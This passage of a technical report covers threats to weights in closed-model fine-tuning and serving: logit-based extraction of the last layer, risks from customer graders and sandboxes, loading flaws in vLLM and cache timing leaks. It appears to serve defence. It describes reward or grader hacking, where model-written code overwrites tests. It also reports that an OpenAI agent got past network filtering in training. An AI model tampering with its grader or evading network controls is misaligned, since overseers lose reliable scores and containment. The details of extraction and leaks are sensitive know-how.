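Rounding errors make every list look slightly independent of the others. Researchers therefore calculate the lists' singular values, which measure how strongly the data vary in each independent direction, and look for a sharp drop. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested this method on six open-weight models and found the width to within one on five of them. On GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, and further analysis showed that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

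The same lists also reveal most of the output matrix, U. The outsider can recover U · G, where G is an unknown square matrix, but not U itself, because a model with output matrix U · G and hidden vectors G⁻¹h would give exactly the same scores. In the running example, U has about 1.05 billion entries, or 1.5% of the model's parameters, and up to 67 million numbers remain undetermined because G is unknown. The calculation does not reveal the weights of the 80 layers that produced h.

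### Extracting the last layer of OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on five OpenAI models in early 2024, with the company's permission. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but a setting called logit bias let customers add a number of their choice to particular tokens' scores. The researchers used it to push different tokens into the top five, which let them read the scores for the whole vocabulary a few at a time.

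| Model | Width | Query cost to find the width | Query cost to recover the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. For ada and babbage, the recovered matrices matched the real ones with a typical error below 0.0007, once the researchers had allowed for the unknown G. The researchers deleted the data afterwards.

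At about the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) at the University of Southern California used the same property on a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 lists for less than $1,000 and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would make the estimate too high. They also made a much weaker inference that the model used around 7 billion parameters for each token, as other models of that width do. They noted that the total could be far higher if the model uses only some of its parameters at a time.

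OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested, among other defences, refusing requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, because the combination made the attack ten times cheaper. By October 2025, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models.

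Finlayson and colleagues thought these changes unnecessary. They argued that knowing the width does not help a rival build a better model, and that the set of possible score lists gives outsiders a fingerprint for checking which model a provider is serving. Customers who cannot compute a hash of their own tuned weights might welcome that. But the fingerprint depends on the output matrix, so it could not distinguish two tuned models whose training did not change that matrix.

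Carlini and colleagues agreed that learning the last layer had no immediate practical consequences, but they were more worried that someone might extend the attack. Their attack was the first to extract precise information about the parameters of a deployed transformer, the design behind almost all current language models.

### What training adds to the signal

Both 2024 studies used inference interfaces, so a provider that has never offered fine-tuning can leak the same information. Fine-tuning lets customers compare the base model with their own version and choose the training data that makes the two differ.

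Finlayson and colleagues describe what such a comparison could reveal if the interface returned enough scores. If the scores change but the set of possible score lists stays the same, the training did not change the output matrix. A low-rank change in that set would suggest that the provider used LoRA on the output matrix, and a larger change would suggest full fine-tuning. They had no efficient way to detect the low-rank case. In the running example, the adapter covers only matrices inside the 80 layers, so the set would not change. For OpenAI's supervised service, whose technique is unnamed, a test like this could narrow down the training method but would not reveal the base weights.

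More recently, Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the adapter itself. In *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, they sent the same inputs to a tuned model and to a local copy of its public base, then trained a classifier on the differences between the outputs. Results varied by model and task. The classifier identified the type of adaptation, such as LoRA, in 21 of 24 cases in its best setting and 12 of 18 in another. It identified the correct broad range for the adapter's rank in 8 of 9 cases in two settings, but in a third it managed only 4 of 9, which could be luck.

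Yao and colleagues could also tell fairly reliably whether two services were running the same private adapter or separately trained ones of the same type. They did much worse at rebuilding an adapter. Their reconstruction was 36% accurate, compared with 52% for a copy made by imitating the model's answers and then converting the result into an adapter. The leak therefore exposes the customer's settings more than anyone's weights. The classifier did little better than chance when the service returned only labels or freely written text. The method also requires a known base model, which the researchers could run themselves. On a closed service, an outsider would have to get the base model's scores from the provider too.

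*Fun-tuning* (Labunets et al., 2025) found that the training loss a fine-tuning service returns can reveal information about the closed model behind it. A provider that has removed log-probabilities from its inference interface should therefore check whether its training reports still contain numbers derived from them.

Giving users gradients would be more serious than giving them a loss value. The fine-tuning function that RAND proposed for trusted researchers would in effect give them gradients at the model's inputs. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Milli and colleagues, which showed that such gradients are enough to copy a small two-layer network almost bit for bit. Nobody has shown anything similar for a large language model, but the result is a good reason to keep such functions away from the public.

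Another design, split fine-tuning, places some of the model's layers on the customer's machine and the rest on the provider's. The two machines exchange activations and gradients where the model is split. In most of the attacks described in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a malicious server reconstructs the customer's data. The exchange could also help a malicious customer, who would see values from inside the model that an ordinary interface hides.

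### Attempts on the inner layers

No known study from 2025 or 2026 recovers the inner layers of a closed language model through a fine-tuning interface. The closest results concern single components studied in isolation.

In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026), Hasan and Vassilev attack one feed-forward block by sending it many slightly different inputs and measuring how its outputs curve in response. Each hidden unit contributes its own pattern of curvature, and separating these patterns reveals the direction of each unit's input weights, but not their size or sign.

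The researchers tested this method on small image classifiers whose blocks take 64 numbers as input. With 8,193 queries, the average alignment between the recovered and true directions was 0.92 or 0.94, depending on the type of block, where 1 would be perfect. They then built a substitute block by keeping these directions fixed and training the remaining parameters to match the original block's outputs. With the substitute in place, the classifier gave the same answer as the original on more than 92% of images.

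The attack takes 2d² + 1 queries, where d is the block's input size. For a block with 8,192 inputs, that is about 134 million queries, each returning thousands of numbers. The need to choose the block's exact inputs and see its raw outputs is a bigger obstacle, because a fine-tuning customer supplies tokens at one end of an 80-layer model and gets scores or text at the other. Hasan and Vassilev write that an attacker could get the necessary access where a service runs a block separately, for example when it divides inference between machines. Split fine-tuning might give similar access.

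Other studies have the same limits. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) studies a kind of block that many current language models use, again in isolation. Its review of earlier research mentions the extraction of a complete network with 1.2 million parameters, but the running example has about 58,000 times as many.

*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) reports that researchers can recover a model with a single attention head (one unit that combines information from different tokens) using a number of queries proportional to the square of its width. By comparison, Llama 3.1 70B has 64 heads in each of its 80 layers. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) says that its setting is somewhat simplified and that its analysis has no immediate implications.

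Carlini and colleagues explain why such methods do not carry over to production models. Many of the methods change an input very slightly and measure the response, but customers can only swap one whole token for another. The methods also assume the model has simpler components than language models use. The algebra that exposes the output matrix does not extend to the layers before it, because they are nonlinear. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for going beyond one layer.

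Even the last layer takes a very large number of queries to determine more precisely. In many models, a normalisation step before the output matrix forces the score lists onto the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse, and finding that ellipse would remove some of the uncertainty about G. According to *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026), the best known method needs a number of queries proportional to the cube of the width. For a width of 8,192, the cube is about 550 billion.

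Research on learning a model's behaviour has made more progress. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) observe that a table of a model's log-probabilities, with opening texts as rows and possible continuations as columns, has roughly low rank. They prove that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with this property from its log-probabilities. "Efficient" means that the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem, but the attack may still need a lot of computation today. The algorithm would produce a model that generates similar text, but it would not recover the original's weights.

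Returning only the top few scores gives limited protection against this kind of copying. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) shows that if those scores are true log-probabilities, the outsider's uncertainty is limited to the probability shared by the remaining tokens. For example, if the top five tokens account for 98%, the outsider is missing only how the model divides the other 2%.

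### Seventy billion numbers

The amount of data an interface returns is not small enough to protect the weights, as a count of the information involved shows. The running example has 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each, or 1.12 trillion bits. If every returned number carried 16 bits of new information about the weights, an attacker would need at least 70 billion numbers.

OpenAI's *Flagship models*, its price list, charges $12 per million output tokens for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and $3.20 for GPT-4.1 mini. These are only sample prices, since OpenAI does not publish either model's size. Assuming that each output token came with one useful number, and ignoring the cost of prompts, the bill would be:

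| Price used | Per million tokens | 70 billion numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, output | $3.20 | $224,000 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, training | $5 | $350,000 |
| GPT-4.1, output | $12 | $840,000 |
| GPT-4.1, training | $25 | $1.75 million |

The training rows apply to an interface that returns one log-probability per training token. A 4-bit copy of the model would contain a quarter of the information, so it would cost $210,000 at GPT-4.1's output price. A rival company or a state could afford any of these sums. At 10,000 numbers per second, collecting 70 billion would take 81 days. The provider might notice the collection, but the interface would not prevent it.

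Precision is not much of an obstacle either. The best method Carlini and colleagues tested recovered logits to about 23 bits, and the best one that didn't use log-probabilities recovered them to 18 bits.

New information is harder to get because only 8,192 of the 128,000 scores for one prompt are independent. An attacker who knows the set of possible score lists can calculate the other 94% from those. Collecting 70 billion independent numbers would take at least 8.5 million prompts, and answers to different prompts may repeat much of the same information about the weights. Using job metrics alone would be impractical, because a 20-step job returns about 1,000 numbers and an attacker would need at least 70 million such jobs.

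But even 70 billion new numbers would not give the attacker the model, because nobody knows how to solve for the weights of the inner layers. Standard algebra can separate the parts of the last layer, where each score is a simple sum of products, but each score depends on almost all the inner layers' weights at once, through 80 nonlinear steps. An attacker could train a new model until its scores matched, but this would again copy the model's behaviour rather than its weights. Many different sets of weights can produce nearly the same scores, and nothing in the training would steer it toward the developer's set.

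This barrier depends on the current state of mathematics, whereas a cap on outgoing data limits what a thief can take even if someone later invents better methods. RAND's suggested ceiling of 7 GB a year for a model of this size is hard to apply to a public service, because ordinary answers to customers could use it up. The provider could still cap the numerical scores separately, or round them and report only averages during training. That would make customers' fine-tuning jobs harder to debug, but it would reduce the information available to any future extraction method.

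## Customer grading code in reinforcement fine-tuning

In reinforcement fine-tuning, some of the graders that score answers are programs written by customers. If such a grader runs on the provider's machines, the provider is running customer code inside a service that also holds a closed model's weights.

### Which parts of the loop read the weights

A reinforcement training step has more stages than a supervised one because the model first has to write the answers it will learn from. The stages below are based on Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, which describes TRL, an open-source training library.

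| Stage | What happens | Needs the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Generation software writes several answers to each prompt | Yes |
| Grading | The grader scores each answer | No |
| Comparison | The trainer compares the scores of answers to the same prompt | No |
| Update | The trainer calculates gradients and changes the weights | Yes |
| Synchronisation | The trainer sends the new weights to the generation software | Yes |

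In GRPO, the method Amazon uses for its Nova models, the comparison stage gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose four answers to one prompt score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, and the other two have no effect.

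The grader needs only the text of each answer and any reference material from the customer, and must return only one number per answer to the trainer. The provider can therefore run the grader on a machine that has never held the weights.

The synchronisation stage also adds exposure. The sample settings in AWS's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) with Amazon Nova models* assign four machines to training and two to generating answers, and both kinds of work need the base model. In the running example, a LoRA job can send the generation machines a new 168 MB adapter after each update. A full fine-tune has to send 140 GB of changed weights repeatedly, and a provider that watches for large transfers has to accept these as normal traffic.

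### Grader types

Most graders contain no customer code. OpenAI's *Graders* describes four basic types:

- **String check.** OpenAI's software compares the answer with a reference text.
- **Text similarity.** OpenAI's software measures how much the two texts overlap.
- **Model grader.** A second OpenAI model reads the answer and returns a score. It needs its own weights, but OpenAI can run it as ordinary inference, and the customer supplies only the prompt and settings.
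- **Python grader.** OpenAI runs a function that the customer wrote.

A multigrader combines several scores with a formula. The customer supplies this formula too, but OpenAI accepts only five arithmetic operators and eight functions, such as `min` and `log`. This leaves little room for an attack if the software that reads the formula rejects everything else.

OpenAI no longer offers a model that customers can train with reinforcement fine-tuning, but Microsoft offers the same grader types on Foundry for o4-mini and, by invitation, for GPT-5.

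### Where the customer's code runs

OpenAI and Microsoft run Python graders in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can read, use and connect to. The customer uploads a function called `grade`, which receives one answer and the matching row of the training file and returns a number. This puts outsiders' code on the provider's machines. It also gives the provider the customer's grading method, which may itself be valuable.

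On Amazon Bedrock, the grading code runs in the customer's own cloud account. According to AWS's *GraderConfig*, the only grader type in Bedrock's programming interface is a function on Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs on demand. Even if a customer picks a model as the judge, Bedrock's console creates a Lambda function for it, according to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*. The training service sends the function a list of records, each with an identifier, the conversation and the reference data. The function returns a total score for each record and a list of named metrics. AWS's training software must still read this reply safely, but it never has to run the customer's program.

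Unlike OpenAI's Python grader, a Lambda function can call external services, and AWS allows this for open-weight models as well as Nova. AWS promised in *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025) that proprietary data "never leaves AWS's secure, governed environment" during the process, but that holds only if the customer's own code keeps the data inside.

The calls to Lambda also send data out of the training service. If AWS's sample settings mean 32 prompts with four answers each, and every answer reaches the limit of 6,000 tokens, one training step sends the customer about 3 MB of text. An intruder who already controlled the generation software could send pieces of the weights instead of the answers. Extracting the 140 GB base model would take at least 46,000 steps, but a 168 MB adapter would take only 55. The provider could make this harder by checking that outgoing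 answers look like ordinary text.

Nova Forge customers can run the whole exchange in their own private network when a task has several turns or a grader needs more than Lambda's 15-minute limit. AWS's *Reinforcement Learning* gives chemistry tools and robot simulations as examples. The trainer stays in a separate training network, and the two sides exchange requests, responses and finished conversations through message queues. None of the customer-side components that AWS lists holds weights. Customers who would rather not manage this environment can use a serverless version, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Custom reward functions for multi-turn reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge* (2026), a repost of an AWS article.

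With Tinker, the grader stays on the customer's machine. Thinking Machines never receives the grader's code, so it doesn't need a sandbox to run it. Customers keep their grading method private, but they have to secure the machine that runs it. Microsoft is testing a similar option, the endpoint grader, which sends answers to a server of the customer's choice. Microsoft's guide still listed it as a private preview, although Microsoft (2026) already recommended it in an April update.

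### What grading costs in delay

A remote grader can leave expensive accelerators idle. Hugging Face notes that generation takes most of the time in a training step, so a quick grader adds little delay wherever it runs, but a slow one can be costly. OpenAI charged $100 per hour of training, and VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* reports that this included grading time. If every grader in a step ran in parallel and used its full two minutes, the wait would cost $3.33 per step.

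AWS advises customers to write Lambda graders that finish in seconds. Its sample settings allow 128 answers per call and 12 calls at once. If a grader takes two seconds per answer and grades them one at a time, a call with 128 answers takes more than four minutes. Splitting the answers among 12 simultaneous calls cuts that to 22 seconds. The sample also lets generation continue during grading, so the model is sometimes trained on answers from a slightly older version of itself.

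Tinker works in cycles of about ten seconds, according to Thinking Machines' *Async and Futures*, and a program that has no request ready when a cycle starts has to wait for the next one. A grader that takes 11 seconds could therefore delay a job almost as much as one that takes 20. The machines divide their time among adapters that often belong to different users, as Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* explains, so a slow grader mostly delays its own job and doesn't leave the machines idle.

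### Limits on the Python grader

OpenAI sets seven limits on customers' Python code but does not explain them, so the security effects below are inferred from how such limits generally work.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 256 kB of code | Uploading large attack tools | An exploit can be much smaller, and the grader can load more code from the training file |
| No network access | Contacting weight storage, internal services or the internet | The score still leaves the sandbox |
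| 2 minutes per run | Endless loops and long computations | Every answer starts another run |
| 2 GB of memory | Starving other programs of memory | An adapter fits, and a program could read a larger file in pieces |
| 1 GB of disk space | Filling the machine's disk | An adapter fits, and files could remain if OpenAI reuses a sandbox |
| 2 processor cores | Slowing down other programs | Programs on the same processor may still leak information through timing |
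| Fixed list of 16 packages | Installing unvetted software | The listed versions keep any flaws that researchers have found since |

Microsoft sets the same limits, except that it allows one core instead of two. Its 16 packages and their version numbers also match those in OpenAI's list, dated 8 May 2025.

Most of these limits mainly keep the service running. The network ban does the most to protect the weights, because it stops grading code from reaching the systems that store them and blocks the easiest ways to send them out.

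The score, a number between 0 and 1, is a much narrower route out of the sandbox. It can carry about 50 bits of hidden information if the provider returns it at full precision. OpenAI's guide describes a request that runs a grader on one sample answer outside any training job, so an attacker could use it to probe the sandbox repeatedly and read the result each time. At 50 bits per request, copying the 140 GB model would take more than 22 billion requests, but copying a 256-bit access key would take only six. The provider therefore has to keep keys out of the sandbox as carefully as the weights, and it could also round the scores so that each carries less information.

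### What has to fail before a grader reaches the weights

If the provider keeps its grading machines apart from its training machines, three protections have to fail in the same attack:

1. **The sandbox boundary.** The grader has to break out onto the machine that hosts it.
2. **Network separation.** That machine has to be able to reach a training machine or the storage that holds the weights.
3. **Credentials.** The attacker needs an identity with permission to read the weights, and to decrypt them if they are in storage.

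As an invented example, if each of the three protections had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would fail together once in a million cases. But a provider might run graders on the training machines to save time. A grader that escaped its sandbox there could find the weights already in memory, without having to cross a network or steal credentials. The chance of it reaching the weights would then be 1%, or 10,000 times higher. OpenAI's and Microsoft's grader guides do not specify where the sandboxes run relative to the training machines.

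The three failures can also share a cause. For example, an engineer who opens a network connection to debug a grader might leave a credential on the same machine. Network controls can fail during training, too. The Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent got past network filtering in a training run in September 2026.

### Containers, user-space kernels and micro-virtual machines

How hard it is to break out of a sandbox depends on its type. Programs open files, allocate memory and use the network through system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The main types of sandbox differ in what handles those calls.

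A **container**, such as one made with Docker, gives a program its own view of files, processes and networks, but the program shares the host machine's kernel. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a flaw in any call available to the container may let the program escape. Containers start quickly and use few resources, but researchers have escaped from them on hosted AI platforms.

A **user-space kernel**, such as Google's gVisor, is a program that runs between the sandbox and the host. It handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. An attacker usually has to break it first and then find a flaw in the host's kernel that those calls can reach. Graders that read and write many small files would run more slowly.

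A **micro-virtual machine** has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features separate it from the host. Amazon built one such system, Firecracker, and uses it for Lambda. To reach the host, an attacker who has taken over the kernel inside the virtual machine must also break the software that creates the virtual machine and supplies its simulated devices. That software can be small because a grader needs no screen, sound card or accelerator. Each micro-virtual machine uses some extra memory and takes a fraction of a second to start.

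Micro-virtual machines suit graders well. The fraction of a second they add matters little next to the time a model takes to write its answers, so speed is a weak reason to use an ordinary container instead. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft names the type of sandbox in its guide. OpenAI identifies its grading environment by an "image tag", a term from containers, but micro-virtual machines can also start from container images, so the term doesn't show which one OpenAI uses. Modal, which sells sandboxes for reinforcement learning, offers both gVisor and virtual machines.

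None of the three types would protect the weights if the provider accidentally made a folder of them available inside the sandbox. All three also allow programs on the same physical processor to leak information through timing.

### Code written by the model

Hostile code can run even if the customer is honest, because the model may write it. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* includes tasks where the score depends on whether the model's code compiles or passes tests. One of AWS's examples asks for a Python function that reverses a string and supplies four test cases. A grader that runs those tests has to execute code that nobody has read.

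CoreWeave, a cloud company, warns that model-written code can change files on the host machine or reach the network. Thinking Machines' *Replicating DeepCoder with Tinker* says a sandbox is essential for running such code.

Some graders could execute the model's output by accident. The mathematics package SymPy is on OpenAI's and Microsoft's lists, and its usual function for turning text such as "2*x + 1" into a formula evaluates the text as Python code. A customer who uses it to check a maths answer may be running whatever the model wrote. A model grader avoids this problem because it only reads the answer, but text in the answer could still manipulate it into giving a high score.

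Training can also make tampering more common. If an answer happens to overwrite the tests or make the checking program report a pass, it gets a high score, and the next update makes similar answers more likely. Providers call this grader hacking or reward hacking, and Microsoft tells customers to watch for scores that rise while answer quality falls. The score does not reward a model for reading weights, but a model that learns to interfere with its grader may find weaknesses in the sandbox that the customer never looked for.

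Where the grader runs determines whose systems the model's code can damage. In OpenAI's sandbox, the model's code runs beside the customer's grading function and reference answer, under the same limits as the function. In Amazon's arrangement, the code runs with whatever network access and permissions the customer gave the Lambda function, so if the function can read a company's whole database, the model's code can too.

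Code written by the model and run on a customer's own machine might be able to read the access key for the training service. With Tinker, anyone who has that key may be able to download the customer's adapters. The DeepCoder recipe therefore runs generated code in a local Docker container by default. Another training recipe from Thinking Machines runs it in Modal's sandboxes instead, which keeps the code off the customer's machine but gives a third company access to the model's output. In either case, customers can protect their adapters by keeping the access key out of the sandbox.

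## Serving many customers' adapters on one base model

A training job may last an hour, but the customer may use the resulting adapter for months. Each time a prompt arrives, the provider has to combine the adapter with the base weights. Many serving systems load the base model once and run each customer's adapter alongside it, instead of keeping a merged model for every customer.

### One base, many adapters

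Papers on serving usually write a layer's inputs x as a row of numbers, so the LoRA correction BA becomes AB:

x(W + AB) = xW + xAB

Merging each customer's adapter AB into the shared base weights W produces a different matrix for each customer. Because x(W + AB) = xW + xAB, the server can instead stack the inputs x from many customers' requests, multiply the whole stack by W in one operation, and then add each request's own xAB.

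This saves time because an accelerator producing one token at a time spends longer reading weights from its memory than doing arithmetic with them. Once it has read W, it can use it for more requests in little extra time. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Punica*, measured 11 milliseconds per token for one short request and 13 for a batch of 32. In the running example, one matrix W is 134 MB, and a customer's A and B for that matrix are about 0.5 MB together. For a batch from 32 customers, the accelerator therefore reads about 151 MB for that matrix, compared with 4.3 GB for 32 merged matrices.

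Most of the accelerator's memory holds the base weights and the KV cache, which stores each token's keys and values so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them. This leaves room for only some of the adapters. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao et al., 2023) keeps all adapters in the machine's main memory and copies only those needed for the current batch to the accelerator. While one batch runs, it checks the queue and fetches adapters for the next. It stores adapters and KV caches in one pool of small pages, so different customers' data can lie side by side. Punica fetches adapters from remote storage when it needs them. Copying an adapter from main memory to the accelerator takes about 2 milliseconds, compared with about 30 to generate a token.

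Sheng and colleagues served 2,000 adapters for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a single 80 GB accelerator at 7.6 requests per second, about 5% slower than with five adapters. With a separate merged model for each customer, the same accelerator handled two requests per second for five customers and ran out of memory at 100, the next number they tried. Five copies of a 14 GB model nearly fill its memory. Chen and colleagues reported 12 times the throughput of existing serving systems, while adding 2 milliseconds per token.

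vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, now works in much the same way. The experiments in *Compress then Serve* (2024) ran many adapters in vLLM with Punica's code for the xAB step. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, a request selects an adapter by giving its name in place of the base model's, and the server can process requests for several adapters and the plain base model together.

### Fewer copies in a shared process

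A provider that kept 1,000 customers' merged models loaded would need 140 TB of accelerator memory for weights. With separate adapters, it could serve the same customers from one 140 GB copy of the base model and 168 GB of adapters in main memory. It would need more copies of the base as traffic grew, but not one for every customer. If it attached the adapters to servers that already ran the base model for ordinary inference, it might need no extra copies.

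As with a shared training engine, one flaw in the software that loads customers' adapters and matches them to requests could expose the base weights and every adapter in memory.

The developer is still better off with a shared server than with many merged models, unless the adapter software makes that server much easier to break into. A customer would be safer with a separate server. Fetching adapters from remote storage, as Punica does, keeps fewer of them in memory, but an intruder might find the credentials to fetch the rest.

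A customer may also want to hide an adapter from the company running the server. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a service that does this by using a processor feature to isolate a virtual machine from its host. The service runs one fixed adapter, and the paper leaves support for several owners sharing a base model to future work.

### Trained adapters, uploaded adapters and run-time loading

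The risk from an adapter file depends on who wrote it. If the provider trained the adapter, its own software set the file's format, names and shapes, and the customer influenced only the numbers, through the training data and settings. If the customer uploaded the adapter, any part of the file could be malicious.

Adapter uploads make most sense for open-weight models. Customers of a closed model normally cannot train an adapter elsewhere, so its provider has little reason to accept uploads, except perhaps to let customers re-upload an adapter they exported earlier.

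vLLM can load adapters when the server starts or while it is running. Loading at run time is off by default, and the documentation strongly discourages exposing it to customers. vLLM's *Security* states that it "is not a secure operation" and that only trusted administrators should be able to reach the two web addresses for loading and unloading adapters. The adapter guide says not to use the feature in production outside "an isolated, fully trusted environment". An older version of the guide was milder, warning that users "may participate in model adapter management".

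A request to load an adapter gives the server a name for the adapter and a path to its files, so anyone who can send such a request can choose which files the server opens. Another option, meant for reinforcement learning, replaces an adapter while keeping its name. An attacker with access to this option might replace another customer's adapter with a hostile one.

With some plugins, an ordinary prompt can also make the server load an adapter. If a request names an adapter that isn't loaded, one plugin looks for a folder with that name, checks the adapter's settings and loads it, according to vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins*. Another downloads adapters from a list of repositories on Hugging Face. vLLM describes remote downloading as insecure and not intended for production.

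Services with thousands of changing adapters can hardly restart a server for each new one, so the tools built around these engines often rely on run-time loading anyway. AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading*, a guide to managing groups of vLLM servers, lists the setting that enables run-time loading as required. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* describes fetching adapters from local files, Amazon's S3 storage or Hugging Face without a restart. KServe's *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService* describes a more cautious approach, loading them at startup. A provider that needs run-time loading can put its own service in front of the engine so customers never choose a path or call the loading function themselves.

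The provider's front end also has to check that a customer is allowed to use the adapter named in a request. vLLM's model list gives each loaded adapter's name and file location. A customer who could read the list directly would learn the names of other customers' adapters, and could use those adapters if nothing checked the request.

### Why some files run code

Many Python programs save data in a format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these instructions can call Python functions. An attacker can therefore write a file that runs system commands as soon as a program loads it. In a shared serving process, those commands would have the process's permissions, including access to the base weights.

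Safetensors, a newer format, is designed to avoid this. A short header lists each matrix's name, number type, shape and position in the file, and the rest of the file is the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and, unlike pickle's loader, has no instructions to carry out, though its code could still contain a bug.

The guide to vLLM's plugins shows adapter weights in a file called `adapter_model.bin`, a name that the machine-learning library PyTorch normally uses for its pickle-based format. To fix CVE-2025-24357, a flaw that let a malicious model run code on the server, vLLM adopted PyTorch's `weights_only=True` option, which is supposed to limit loading to harmless data. But GitLab's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025) explains that the option did not work reliably before PyTorch 2.6.0, so updating vLLM alone was not enough. Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025) adds that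 a default installation of vLLM came with PyTorch 2.5.1. The flaw concerned model files, but it could plausibly have affected adapters too, because PyTorch would load a `.bin` adapter with the same function.

Researchers have since reported other ways to attack vLLM through files and inputs. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) describes a flaw in a feature that accepts lists of numbers in place of prompt text, and GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) reports that the first fix was insufficient. Three more flaws involve whole models and appear in Nixpkgs Security Tracker's *NIXPKGS-2026-0078* (2026), NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* and NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026).

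| What the attacker supplies | What it can do | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt as lists of numbers (CVE-2025-62164) | Crash the server, possibly run code | vLLM first turned the feature off by default, then added protection in a later change |
| Model whose settings point to Python code | Run that code without the operator's permission | vLLM 0.14.0 |
| Malicious model (CVE-2026-27893) | Run code even when the operator has forbidden it | vLLM 0.18.0 |
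| Malicious model (CVE-2026-41523) | Run code if Python is in its optimised mode | vLLM 0.22.0 |

These four flaws show that loading software is a weak point in an engine that providers may use for closed models, though none shows that an adapter alone can run code. Safetensors would not have been a complete defence, because in the second case the code came from a model's settings rather than its weights file. A provider that accepts uploads would therefore do better to read the matrices and a few settings in a separate sandbox, write them to a new file, and give only that file to the serving process.

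### Timing leaks between tenants

Tenants can also learn about one another without breaking into the server. With prefix caching, vLLM can reuse one prompt's KV cache for a later prompt that begins with the same text, which makes the later answer start sooner. An attacker can guess the beginning of another tenant's prompt, send it, and time the first token of the answer to test the guess.

vLLM calls this a known vulnerability, CVE-2025-46570, and cites research in which cached and uncached prefixes of only eight tokens were almost perfectly distinguishable. The reported score, an AUC of 0.99, means that timing would rank a randomly chosen cached prefix ahead of an uncached one 99% of the time. *Mirage* (2026) describes an earlier attack, PromptPeek, that recovers prompts by testing possible continuations in this way. Guessing is easiest when the attacker knows most of the text, such as a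 standard form with one private field. vLLM stores the cache only in complete blocks of tokens, so the attacker has to guess a whole block before seeing any difference.

The timing attack mainly threatens people who share an adapter or use the plain base model. The same words produce different keys and values under different adapters, so vLLM includes the adapter's identity when it labels a cache block, according to vLLM's *Prefix caching*. Two customers who each use their own adapter should therefore never share a block, even on the same server.

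That protection can disappear when several servers share an external cache. In *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined three ways of connecting vLLM to such a cache. All three labelled entries by their tokens and some basic model details, but not by adapter. In one test, they trained two adapters to classify reviews with opposite labels. One adapter's accuracy on 100 short reviews fell from 94% to 64% when the server gave it cache entries made with the other. No attacker was involved and the server reported no error, but some customers would have received the answer that another customer's adapter would give.

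The shared caches also left out vLLM's defence against timing attacks, a secret value called a salt that customers or providers can attach to requests. Only requests with the same salt are supposed to share cache entries. Song and colleagues used another server to time a list of candidate prompts and tried to pick out the one that a victim had sent with a salt. They were always right with up to ten candidates, and 93% of the time with 100. The attack works only if the victim's prompt is on the list.

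SGLang, another serving engine, fixed part of the problem in version 0.5.20 by separating salts and adding an identifier for each adapter. But the identifier depends on the adapter's name and location, so when Song and colleagues replaced the weights at the same location, the new adapter still received the old one's cache entries. Their own fix uses a fingerprint of the adapter's contents and added no more than 0.34 milliseconds to a cache hit in their tests.

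Timing attacks do not always work this well. Song and colleagues found that heavy traffic to the shared cache hid the timing difference. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) similarly found that, with ordinary prefix caching, a busy server can make cached prompts as slow as uncached ones. The signal's strength also depends on the hardware. Relying on traffic for protection is still risky because an attacker can wait for a quiet hour.

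Salts are a more dependable defence, but vLLM does not add them by default. They also make the cache less useful, because the server must reprocess the same text, such as a standard set of instructions, for each salt. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes a compromise that keeps each new block private until a check finds nothing sensitive in it. An error in the check could expose private text until the system detected the problem and stopped sharing the block.

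### What adapter loading could reveal

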